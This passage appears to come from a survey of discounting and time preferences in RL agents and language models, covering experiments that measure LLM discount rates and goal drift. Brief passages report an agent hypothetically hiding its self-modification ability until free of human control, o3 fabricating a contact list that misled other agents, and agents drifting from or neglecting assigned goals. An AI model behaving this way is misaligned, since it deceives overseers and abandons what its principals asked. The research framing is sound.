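*Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) instead uses the agent's confidence to balance short-horizon and long-horizon estimates. When several actions look about equally good, the agent relies on its short-horizon estimates, and when one action stands out, it shifts towards the long-horizon ones. Across three standard control tasks, this agent did 5 to 17 per cent better than a hyperbolic agent of the 2019 type. On a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the average discount factor in the mixture rose from 0.782 to 0.816 during training. It also varied between 0.773 and 0.951 depending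 on the car's position and speed.

By Lattimore and Hutter's standard, such an agent isn't guaranteed to keep its plans, since it may compare the same two future rewards differently from one moment to the next. Both papers evaluate their agents on performance, not on whether they keep plans. The agents' discount factors are a learning aid and serve a different purpose from those of a planner or a consumer. Samiei and colleagues train the mixture to predict the total undiscounted reward, so the designer's objective doesn't favour early rewards. A change in the agent's apparent patience may just mean that it has learned which estimates to trust.

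### An agent that can rewrite its own weights

Unlike a person, a program might be able to edit its own discount weights. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, ask what an advanced agent would do with this ability. Their agent multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Tuesday it will choose between 16 units at once and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10, so it wants to wait, but on Tuesday it will value them at 16 and 15 and take the 16.

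If the agent can rewrite itself on Monday without cost, it will change its weights to

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of days since the rewrite. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 units are worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 units are worth 30/3 = 10. The agent waits, as it wanted to on Monday. It has attached its Monday weights to dates and kept the hyperbola.

Switching to exponential weights would serve the Monday agent less well. With δ = 0.5, which keeps Tuesday's weight the same, the new agent would compare 16 with 15 on Tuesday and take the 16. More generally, an agent that judges its successors by its present weights can't do better than to give them the same weight for each date. A successor with any other relative weights would choose a worse plan in some environment.

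An agent that doesn't rewrite itself until Tuesday will keep its Tuesday weights and take the 16. Self-modification thus makes an agent consistent from then on, but the agent keeps the preferences it had when it made the change.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a self-modifying agent will not choose to change its values or its discounting. The two results agree for an agent that is already consistent. Attaching its weights to dates would not change any of its choices, so it has no reason to do so.

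Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons why an inconsistent agent might leave its weights alone. Its designers may have blocked such changes, or it may have a direct aversion to altering itself. It may find another way to bind its later self, such as leaving that self with fewer resources or less information. It may also wait until it is free of human control, to hide its ability to modify itself. Time dilation could also cause problems, because a copy that travelled at close to the speed of light would return with a smaller m than the original, and so with different preferences.

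## Time preferences measured in language models

Unlike a programmed learner, a language model has no setting from which a designer can read its discount weights, so researchers estimate them by asking the model questions that economists and psychologists ask people, such as whether it would take 100 dollars now or 110 in a year. The payments are always hypothetical. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) gives some support for using hypothetical payments with people, but that support may not extend to language models, because people can at least imagine spending the money.

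### From answers to a discount rate

Some researchers ask the model to choose between a sooner amount and a later one, one choice at a time, and vary the later amount. Others show it a list of such choices and ask where it would switch from the sooner amount to the later one, or ask it to name the later amount that would be as good as 100 dollars now. A model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers therefore repeat their questions and fit a curve to how often the model chooses the later amount.

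Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, used a standard choice model from economics:

P(sooner) = S^(1/μ) / (S^(1/μ) + L^(1/μ)).

Here S is the value of the sooner payment, L is the value of the later one after discounting at an annual rate r, and μ measures how random the choices are. Suppose r is 10 per cent, μ is 0.05 and value is proportional to money. The model then chooses 100 dollars now 72 per cent of the time when the alternative is 105 dollars in a year, 50 per cent when it is 110, and 15 per cent when it is 120. The researcher estimates r and μ by finding the values that make the recorded answers most likely. This method produces a rate for almost any set of answers, even answers that follow no discount curve, so a fitted rate means little without a check on how well the curve fits.

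Goli and Singh estimated notably higher discount rates for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than for people. A year later, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted hyperbolic curves to choices about sums of up to 1,000 dollars and delays from one month to 50 years, and also found that every model discounted more steeply than people. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 find the opposite. Newer models account for some of the change, but different questions may also contribute, because even a model from 2024 can look patient in the newer tests.

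### Implied interest rates

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model had to choose, on behalf of a user, between 100 dollars now and some amount later, and explain its choice. For a delay of one year, the later amount ranged from 101 to 120 dollars in one-dollar steps. They asked each question 20 times, half the time with the options in reverse order.

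A perfectly consistent chooser would take the 100 whenever the later amount is below some threshold and wait whenever it is above. For each model, Fish and colleagues find the interest rate whose thresholds best fit the model's choices, and give a higher reliability score the closer the fit. With all delays combined, the implied rates range from 3.8 per cent a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reliability was at least 0.80 out of 1 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models tended to score higher.

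The table shows the implied annual rates of five models, in per cent, for each delay.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 9.0 |

An exponential discounter would have the same rate in every column, and GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus come close to that. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro Preview have a much higher rate over one month, as a hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounter would.

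Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had already found that a hyperbola fits GPT-4o's answers closely. Across the models they tested, hyperbolic fits improved with size and exponential fits got worse, though they left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. They infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve doesn't show this, since a hyperbola with a large k gives next year very little weight. The nearly constant discount rates of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus suggest that more capable models needn't be more hyperbolic.

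Fish and colleagues suggest that the one-month rates may instead be high because any later payment brings a fixed amount of inconvenience. This explanation fits GPT-4o rather well. A charge of 60 cents for any delayed payment, plus a constant 5.5 per cent a year, would give rates of 12.7, 6.7, 6.1 and 5.6 per cent. But replacing the charge with a β of 0.994 would give the same figures, because the sooner payment in this test is always an immediate 100 dollars. Larger sums would distinguish the two explanations, since 60 cents hardly matters next to 10,000 dollars.

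Gemini 3 Pro Preview once chose 100 dollars now over 105 dollars in a month. It explained that the payer might default, that the user might need the cash, and that five dollars wasn't worth the trouble of keeping track of the payment. Such explanations may not reveal what produced the choice, but none of these three reasons is simply a preference for having money sooner.

Fish and colleagues also told the models which annual rate to apply, from 1 to 20 per cent, and offered them amounts close to the point of indifference. The 15 models that took this test chose correctly between 94 and 100 per cent of the time. So the default rates don't come from an inability to calculate, and an operator who wants a particular constant rate can state it. In a test of 36 names and six models, adding a user's name to the prompt made no significant difference to the rates, and differences between models explained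 98 per cent of the variation.

### Values of β and δ outside the usual range

Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models to name the amounts that would be as good as 100 dollars now if they arrived in one year (X) or in ten years (Y). They ran 100 separate sessions with each model. With quasi-hyperbolic weights, 100 = βδX and 100 = βδ¹⁰Y, which gives

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX).

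The reported estimates of β and δ were higher for the models than for people in almost all of the 53 countries compared. Four models had a δ above 1, which would mean that rewards gain value the longer they are delayed, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a median β of 1.13.

The δ figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary of the answers, in which the models' median X lies between 100 and 110 dollars and their median Y between 150 and 310. Any Y larger than X gives a δ below 1, and these ranges allow only values from 0.88 to 0.97. Either the summary or the fitted values probably contain a mistake.

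Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok treat Gemini's β as a sign of poor reasoning, but researchers who study people don't always rule out a β above 1. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* allows for it and calls it "future bias". Some of Halevy's students also wanted more compensation for waiting when both payments were in the future.

The models may simply be picking a round interest rate separately for each question. The median value of Y among the seven models is 259 dollars, which is what 100 dollars becomes, to the nearest dollar, after ten years at 10 per cent compound interest. The median value of X is 105 dollars, or 5 per cent interest for one year. Together these give a β of 1.05, so a model that answers this way can look future-biased without having any settled attitude to the future.

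### Answers that fit no discount curve

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both the delay and the premium, meaning how much larger the later payment was in percentage terms. They then fitted a surface to the probability of waiting:

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁·delay + b₂·premium),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model is indifferent where the sum in brackets is zero. For anyone who discounts, the premium at that point rises with the delay. This is true even of a hyperbolic discounter, whose daily discount rate falls as the wait gets longer.

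For Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, the premium fell as the delay grew. Discount weights that decline with delay cannot produce this pattern, so a discount rate fitted to the same answers would be meaningless. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the premium rose with delay, as expected, though the model discounted only weakly over short delays. Both models reasoned step by step before answering. Tak and colleagues restricted this part of the study to such models because the others often broke basic rules of rational choice.

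How researchers ask also matters a great deal. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to reply with only the number of the first line at which it would take the later payment. An instruction came before the list, for example to be future-oriented, to be present-oriented, or to act as a finance minister.

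This list can only measure discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so an instruction can change a model's measured factor by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came near that maximum when told to be future-oriented in one run and present-oriented in another. They also became more patient when given the role of finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Telling the models that they were people living in Iran, Europe or the United States made no clear difference.

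Most of the other models barely responded to the instructions about time. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while GPT-4o's answers were scattered, and it discounted more when told to be future-oriented. Yet Fish and colleagues gave the same version of GPT-4o a reliability score of 0.87. Their test let it make one choice at a time and explain itself, whereas Mazyaki and colleagues asked for a single number for a whole list. A model that misreads the list still receives a discount factor, so the test by Mazyaki and colleagues measures skill with the format as well as patience.

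### A questionnaire and a finer search

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured discounting in two ways and got conflicting results. The first was a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. The score is the hyperbolic discount rate, k, that best fits all 27 answers.

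On this measure, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B had a k of 0.0016 per day and Qwen3-4B had 0.0025, compared with about 0.013 for people in an earlier study. The models' values were therefore about 5 to 8 times lower than the human one. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give the range as 3 to 8 times because they include a result from Qwen3-4B when it was told to play a heroin user.

They then gave the two Qwen models the same 27 items again, but varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find the exact amount at which the model changed its answer. Each change of answer gives a separate value of k.

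| Model | k from the questionnaire | Items with a switching point, of 27 | Median k at those points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 26 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 24 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 8 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | 9 | 0.002 |

Qwen3-4B's questionnaire score implies that it would give up 50 dollars today for 54 in a month. Its median switching point implies that it would require 77 dollars, more than the 70 that a typical person would require. The median for Qwen3-8B is based on only 8 items, because the search found no switching point in the other 19.

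The results were still unclear when the models were asked to reason before answering. Qwen3-4B now had switching points on only 10 items, and it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing possible inflation. That choice implies a k above 2.7 per day, about a thousand times its questionnaire score. In the role of a heroin user, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but switched to waiting when the later amount was $925. It gave almost the same reasons both times, all in favour of taking the money today. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, explaining that the delay might help with impulse control.

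The questionnaire can't reveal this kind of behaviour because it tests each item at only one later amount. The finer search also has a weakness. It finds a switching point by repeatedly halving the range, which works only if there is just one. If a model's answers go back and forth as the later sum rises, the search still reports a single amount. The finding that models are several times more patient than people therefore holds for the questionnaire, but these two models show that it may be a poor guide to choices at other amounts.

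### Choosing under a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a test with a right answer. Each model made 960 choices between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). Most prompts stated a time horizon, the date by which the outcome has to count. With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the six-month option pays out in time, so a coherent agent chooses it no matter how patient it is.

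Only frontier models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, scored 95 to 100 per cent on these horizons. Qwen3-4B scored 24 per cent, and with a two-year horizon it chose the ten-year payment 82 per cent of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 50 per cent because it almost always picked whichever option was listed first.

The Claude models took the six-month payment at every horizon below ten years and nearly always took the larger one at ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues regard this as a crude cut-off rather than reasoning about the deadline. But the larger payment arrives at exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would switch at the same point. Moving that payment to year seven, for example, would show whether the switch moves with it. The better evidence for their view is that the smaller Claude models became sensitive to the order of the options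 at horizons of 20 and 50 years.

Order effects were also strong when the prompt gave no horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94 per cent of the time when it came second and 17 per cent when it came first. Its average of 55 per cent mostly reflects the order of the options rather than a mild preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment more than 90 per cent of the time in either order.

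GPT-5.4 always waited for 300,000 dollars but waited for 100,000 dollars only 62.5 per cent of the time. Getting five times as much after another nine and a half years is a return of about 17 per cent a year, whereas its predecessor GPT-5 accepted about 5 per cent in *EconEvals*. Either the newer model is much less patient or, more likely, a rate measured on 100 dollars doesn't apply to a large investment.

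### Finding and steering the preference inside a model

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has open weights, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues could look for the source of its choices in its activations, the numbers that each of its 36 layers passes to the next. They trained simple classifiers to tell short-term from long-term text from these numbers alone, and the best, at layer 26, was right 99.2 per cent of the time.

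A classifier shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers copied activations from a run with one time horizon into a run with another and checked whether the choice changed. This and related methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, especially the part of layer 24 that moves information between words.

Within these layers, the model arranges time horizons in order from seconds to centuries. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, the horizons collapse into two groups, one for each choice. The model therefore holds more detailed information about time than its answers to the deadline test show. The same layers also track whether earlier steps in a calculation contained errors, so they are not specific to time.

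Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tried to change the preference by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations as it ran. At layer 22, the strongest setting they used multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4. On 13 open questions, such as what a team in difficulty should focus on, adding the vector made the advice more strategic, and subtracting it shifted the advice toward immediate steps. Layer 26, where the classifier worked best, was a poor place to intervene. At slightly higher strengths, the text became incoherent.

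They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. Another language model scored the open answers, and nobody checked its scores against human ratings. Both tests measure how long-term an answer sounds, not the model's discount rate or whether it responds correctly to a deadline. Even if steering did lower a model's discount rate, that wouldn't make its plans consistent, because a hyperbolic agent that measures delays from each new decision still breaks some of its plans, even with a small k.

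### A model with no earlier self

Every study in this section tests a model at a single moment. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok, for example, ran each trial in a new session with no memory of the others. Halevy could ask a student in week 4 about a choice the student had made in week 0, but a model in a new session has no earlier choice to keep or abandon.

The closest these methods come to testing consistency is a static comparison. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests stationarity by offering a model a smaller reward now or a larger one later, then moving both into the distant future and checking whether the model's ranking changes. The tests that swap the order of the options or change the user's name are even more basic, since they check only whether the model has a stable answer.

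If fresh sessions on day 0 and day 30 receive the same words, their answers will be the same apart from chance, which makes the model time invariant. By Halevy's proposition, a static reversal might then seem to imply a dynamic one.

This reasoning is sound for a system that puts each decision to a fresh session and passes on no record of its plans. Most agents on long tasks don't work that way. The agents in the business simulations of *EconEvals*, for instance, can write notes and read them in later periods. By day 30, such an agent's prompt may include its plan and a record of everything that has happened since. The prompt has changed since day 0, so time invariance isn't guaranteed. The agent might stick to its earlier choice because of the written plan, or it might ignore the plan, and answers from a fresh session don't show which.

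Time invariance can also fail because the operator changes the model. Suppose an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro plans to turn down 100 dollars next spring in favour of 109 a year later. At that model's one-year rate of 5.3 per cent, the agent will wait for anything above 105.40. If the operator has switched to Gemini 3 Pro Preview by then, the rate is 12 per cent and the agent will wait only for at least 112.70, so it takes the 100. The plan would fail even if each model discounted at a constant rate, as it did for the exponential agent whose δ fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

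A direct test would have an agent choose between two dated payments and record its choice. Later in the same session, the tester would move the current date forward and offer the payments again. Repeating the later offer in a new session, with the same facts but no record of the earlier choice, would show how much the record affects the agent's decision. Choices between two payments might still not predict what the agent does over a long task.

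## Shifting priorities in language-model agents over many steps

An agent on a long task makes many decisions, and each decision adds to the record the agent reads before making the next. In the waiting task of Bogdanov and colleagues, the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, so an observer can see exactly when its choice changes.

### Twenty chances to take the smaller reward

The task is modelled on the marshmallow experiments. At each of 20 steps, which the prompts call minutes, the agent either waits or eats its marshmallow, which ends the run with a reward of 1. Waiting to the end earns 2. Bogdanov and colleagues ran the task 84,540 times with eight models, several of them small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B. They varied whether an agent could see what other agents did, whether it had to question itself before answering, and which persona it played.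 The persona could be a child, an adult or a senior, and could crave marshmallows, like them or feel neutral about them.

According to the paper, 17.6 per cent of agents claimed the smaller reward early. Its count of 14,025 such runs is 16.6 per cent of the total, so the published figure is probably an average over experimental conditions. The paper also gives an "initial eat rate" of 6.2 per cent, which is the share of all agents that claimed at minute 1. About a third of the early claims therefore came in that minute.

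Another published figure, a median of 17 minutes among the agents that claimed, can't be right. The average run lasted 16.47 steps. Agents that waited to the end contributed at least 15.7 steps to that average, which leaves the claimers an average of less than five steps each, so most claims came early. If half of the claimers had waited 17 minutes, the average for all claimers would be at least 8.5.

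Each agent wrote a thought before it claimed, and another language model sorted these thoughts into seven categories. In the first six minutes, 42.6 per cent were about impulse or craving. In the last six minutes, 16.0 per cent were, while 42.4 per cent weighed costs against benefits and 19.7 per cent mentioned fatigue or boredom. Bogdanov and colleagues don't think the models were really tired. They suggest that models have learned how people write about self-control, or that a prompt that gives the time as the seventeenth minute makes talk of fatigue natural, and they leave open which matters more. Different models also tended to claim at different times, so part of the shift may be due to which models were claiming at each stage.

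### Why discounting doesn't produce late claims

Suppose the agent's discount weights depend only on delay and never rise as the delay grows. With n steps left, claiming is worth 1 and waiting to the end is worth 2·D(n), where D(n) is the weight on a reward n steps away. The agent waits if D(n) is at least 1/2. If it waits at the start, with 20 steps left, then D(20) is at least 1/2. The delay shortens with each step, so D(n) stays at least 1/2 and the agent should keep waiting.

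The table shows what waiting is worth to four agents. Claiming is always worth 1.

| Weights (per step) | 20 steps left | 10 left | 5 left | 1 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.97 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 1.72 | 1.94 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.04 | 1.11 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.54 |

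The agents in the top three rows wait throughout. The agent in the bottom row claims at once, so it never reaches the later columns. Foresight makes no difference because no agent would later overturn its first decision.

Unlike the 100 dollars in the 110/100 example, the smaller reward here is available immediately from the first step, so present bias is at full strength throughout and only the larger reward gets closer. The task could detect reversals with a small change, which is to let the agent claim the smaller reward only at step 15. At the start, the agent with k = 0.3 would then value the smaller reward of 1 at 0.18 and the larger reward of 2, available at step 20, at 0.29, so it would plan to wait. At step 15, it would value the smaller reward at 1 and the larger at 0.80, so it would claim the smaller one.

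The argument needs some assumptions, and each points to another possible cause of late claims:

- **The agent's patience doesn't fall during the run.** An exponential agent whose δ dropped from 0.99 to 0.90 at step 10 would wait at first, when waiting was worth 1.64, and then claim, when it was worth 0.70. Fixed-date weights that fall over time can't cause this, because the weight on the last step only grows relative to the weight on the current one.
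- **The agent doesn't come to doubt the reward.** A constant risk that the reward will vanish acts like exponential discounting. Growing suspicion could cause a late claim, although the rules of this task stated the reward as certain.
- **Waiting doesn't become more unpleasant.** A constant cost per step makes no difference, since less of it remains as time passes. A large cost near the end could make a present-biased agent give up when it got there, but here each step required only another short reply.
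- **The agent doesn't choose at random.** Purely random claims would be equally likely at every step. If errors are more common when the options are close in value, late claims should be rarer than early ones. Under the choice rule that Goli and Singh fitted to language models, with μ = 0.2, the agent with k = 0.04 would claim 37 per cent of the time with 20 steps left and 7 per cent with five left.

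Discounting with some noise therefore predicts that the hazard, the chance that an agent still waiting will claim at the next step, starts high and then falls. The pooled results fit this pattern, with 6.2 per cent claiming at minute 1 and few later on. Bogdanov and colleagues plot the hazard without printing its values, but other figures put a limit on it. Thoughts with arguments both for waiting and for claiming made up 0.8 per cent of those in the first six minutes, 2.8 per cent in the last six and about 1.25 per cent overall. Late claims were therefore at most about a quarter of all claims, so the average hazard in the last six minutes was below 1 per cent per minute.

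The pattern differs between models. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B claimed mostly in the first two or three minutes, while GPT-4o-mini hardly ever claimed. In Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, the hazard of claiming was high at first, fell, and rose again between minutes 14 and 19. Neither discounting nor constant noise predicts that second rise, so something must have changed during the run. The most obvious candidate is the growing record of earlier replies, but the experiment didn't test this.

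In one printed example, GPT-4o-mini played an adult with no strong feelings about marshmallows. It waited until minute 17 and then ate. Delay alone could explain both the waiting and the eating only if a reward three minutes away counted for less than one 20 minutes away.

The early claims fit discounting better, but they may only show that the models were acting out their personas. The odds of claiming at any step were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult one. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, almost every agent waited until the end.

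### Drift towards a competing goal

Most long tasks don't offer a small reward at every step, but an agent can still gradually stop pursuing its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent, for example, to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then used emails and news articles to pressure it to make more money instead, without ever ordering it to change its goal. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds for each setting.

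Drift was measured against a baseline run without pressure. If the agent put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. With an ordinary prompt and 30 simulated quarters of pressure, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit. A prompt that stressed the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of this drift.

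In a harder version, the instructions told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means to its environmental goal and then switch back. Even with the emphatic prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with 64 quarters of profit-seeking and more than 90,000 tokens of text, but in the hardest runs it kept a few it should have sold. In general, agents drifted more by keeping stocks they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

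To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main problem. Next, they kept the incoming messages but replaced each of the agent's replies with the same meaningless sentence. The more of these replies the record contained, the more the agents drifted, presumably because they continued the pattern they saw. Models that drifted more in this test tended to have drifted more before, but few of these correlations were statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

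The test with a repeated token can't rule out discounting, because it removed the simulated quarters along with the text. Another test in the same paper is more useful for that purpose, because it swapped the models' records but kept the number of quarters the same. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced, and Claude drifted more when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were too small to be statistically significant, but a later study made this kind of swap its main experiment.

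### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same simulated fund, with profit as the goal. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all kept to that goal through 30 quarters of pressure, with only minor fluctuations. Each model then took over after a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only the two GPT-5 models recovered reliably.

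When the inherited record also included a planned switch of goals after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The other models usually invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

Unclear instructions explain at least some of this failure to sell, although it looks like procrastination because the agent leaves an unwelcome task for another quarter. In the takeover test without a switch of goals, GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't make clear that the budget included stocks already held. With a clearer prompt, it followed the goal consistently, even though the new wording didn't make selling less costly or bring any reward closer.

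In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the agent's instructions after 15 quarters from pursuing profit to keeping emissions low. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude and all the GPT and Gemini models switched. An agent that continues the pattern in its record will keep a goal it should have dropped and will also adopt another agent's departure from the goal, and present bias predicts neither behavior.

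The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the goal was to see insured patients first but the pressure was to treat the sickest first, most models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's record. Menon and colleagues think this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, though they mention other explanations, including the models' own values.

Values do seem to affect the direction of drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give those values up. Violations tended to become more frequent as a run went on, particularly when the code contained comments in favour of them. The agent's growing weight on a lasting good could be mistaken for a falling discount rate. An agent with a consistent plan would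 also shift its weight over time if it discounted two objectives at different rates, favouring the one with the lower rate more and more. But that shift would depend on the date, not on comments in the code.

Some drift may come from forgetting. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single drift score combines. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the text the model reads later, perhaps because a summary left it out. In binding drift, the goal and the object it concerns are both still in the text, but the model no longer connects them. Repeating the goal in every prompt should help with commitment drift but may do little for binding drift.

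### Agents that run for days or months

Records of long deployments show more ordinary reasons for changes of plan, such as new instructions. AI Digest runs the AI Village, where agents built on models from several companies work together for months. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, people usually give the agents a new goal each Monday. An observer who saw only the agents' activity would see their priorities change sharply most weeks, without seeing that each change followed an instruction.

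Other changes in the Village were real failures. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes GPT-5 and o3 neglecting their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks. The model o3 also invented a 93-person contact list and convinced the other agents that it existed, and the group lost eight hours as a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro believed for two weeks that it was trapped, when it was only clicking in the wrong place. The contact list and the supposed trap were mistakes of fact. The spreadsheets are harder to explain, but nothing suggests they offered a sooner reward.

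Andon Labs, which puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, has seen similar problems. The Decoder reported that in the company's early simulations of a vending business, every model had some runs that went off course after the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Few of those runs recovered. A wrong belief about a delivery can completely change an agent's plans without changing its preferences.

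Andon Labs' real businesses have had mixed results. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), co-founder Lukas Petersson says the first one, a vending machine in Anthropic's office, was doing well after six months. Within a year the company had moved on to shops and cafés. A café in Stockholm did worse. Posts collected by AI Engineer (2026) show that Gemini 3.1 Pro spent about $15,000 with suppliers while taking in about $9,000. Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, and results improved modestly, though Petersson warns that conditions had changed too. If the café's ordering changed after the switch, the simplest explanation is that a different model was placing the orders.

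*OpenLife* (2026) provides a better record for this purpose because its charts mark the dates of major changes to the system. It follows six agents that run continuously and talk to people and to one another. Because the agents rarely acted on their own initiative, the operators removed instructions that had discouraged independent action, merged the agents' sessions, gave each agent $15 a day and reworked the information it received. The agents' outputs grew more distinct from one another over the same record. Without the marked dates, a reader could easily mistake an effect of the operators' changes for a development in the agents.

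Chance also affects what an agent does over many steps. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes 13 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each lasting 30 hours and starting from the same state of the same simulated world. The agents differed markedly in what they did and when. They all used the same model, so if it has discount weights, all 13 started with the same ones. Small random differences early on probably grew as each agent read its own notes and built on them. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes four stations that started with the same prompt and 20 dollars each and also turned out very differently. But each ran on a different model, so chance may have had less to do with it.

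A single long run therefore can't show why an agent's priorities changed. No agent in these records planned to wait for a reward due on a set date and then took a smaller one when it became available. That may be because the agents seldom faced such a choice.

### What each explanation predicts

Drift should produce different signs from a reversal caused by discounting. The table compares the signs expected from an agent that restarts its delay-based weights at each decision with those expected from an agent that continues patterns in its record.

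| | Restarted discount weights | Drift from the record |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the change | A dated reward or cost comes near | Pressure, or earlier actions that departed from the goal |
| Direction | Towards sooner rewards and later costs | Towards whatever the record or the pressure favours |
| Same date, different record | Same choice | Different choice |
| Same record, both options postponed | The original preference returns | The change remains |
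| Fresh session, same date and facts | The change remains | The change disappears |

The inherited-drift experiment covers the third row. It compared a new agent with one that had run from the start, in the same quarter and with the same instructions. Only the record and portfolio the new agent inherited were different, and several models made different choices.

Both causes can affect the same agent. A written plan in the record may keep a present-biased agent to its first choice, and a record of hasty choices may make a patient agent hasty. New information complicates the comparison further, because the operator may have wanted the agent to change its choice in response. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no standard criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift. For discounting, at least, the definition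 of a plan as a policy provides one. The agent has kept its plan if it does what it would have chosen in advance for those circumstances.

### Preferences in questionnaires and in games

A study of other preferences gives reason to doubt that an agent's discount rate, measured by questionnaire, would predict how it acts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. It used 15 sets of questions, ten established and five designed for the study, to estimate how much each model cared about its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It then estimated the same preferences from the models' choices in three games, in which two players shared the benefits of a public good, the risk of a collective loss or a resource they could exhaust.

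Without a persona, all three models gave their own and their partner's payoff about equal weight in the questionnaires, but gave the partner's payoff almost no weight in the games. They also gave less weight to the environment in the games than their questionnaire answers suggested.

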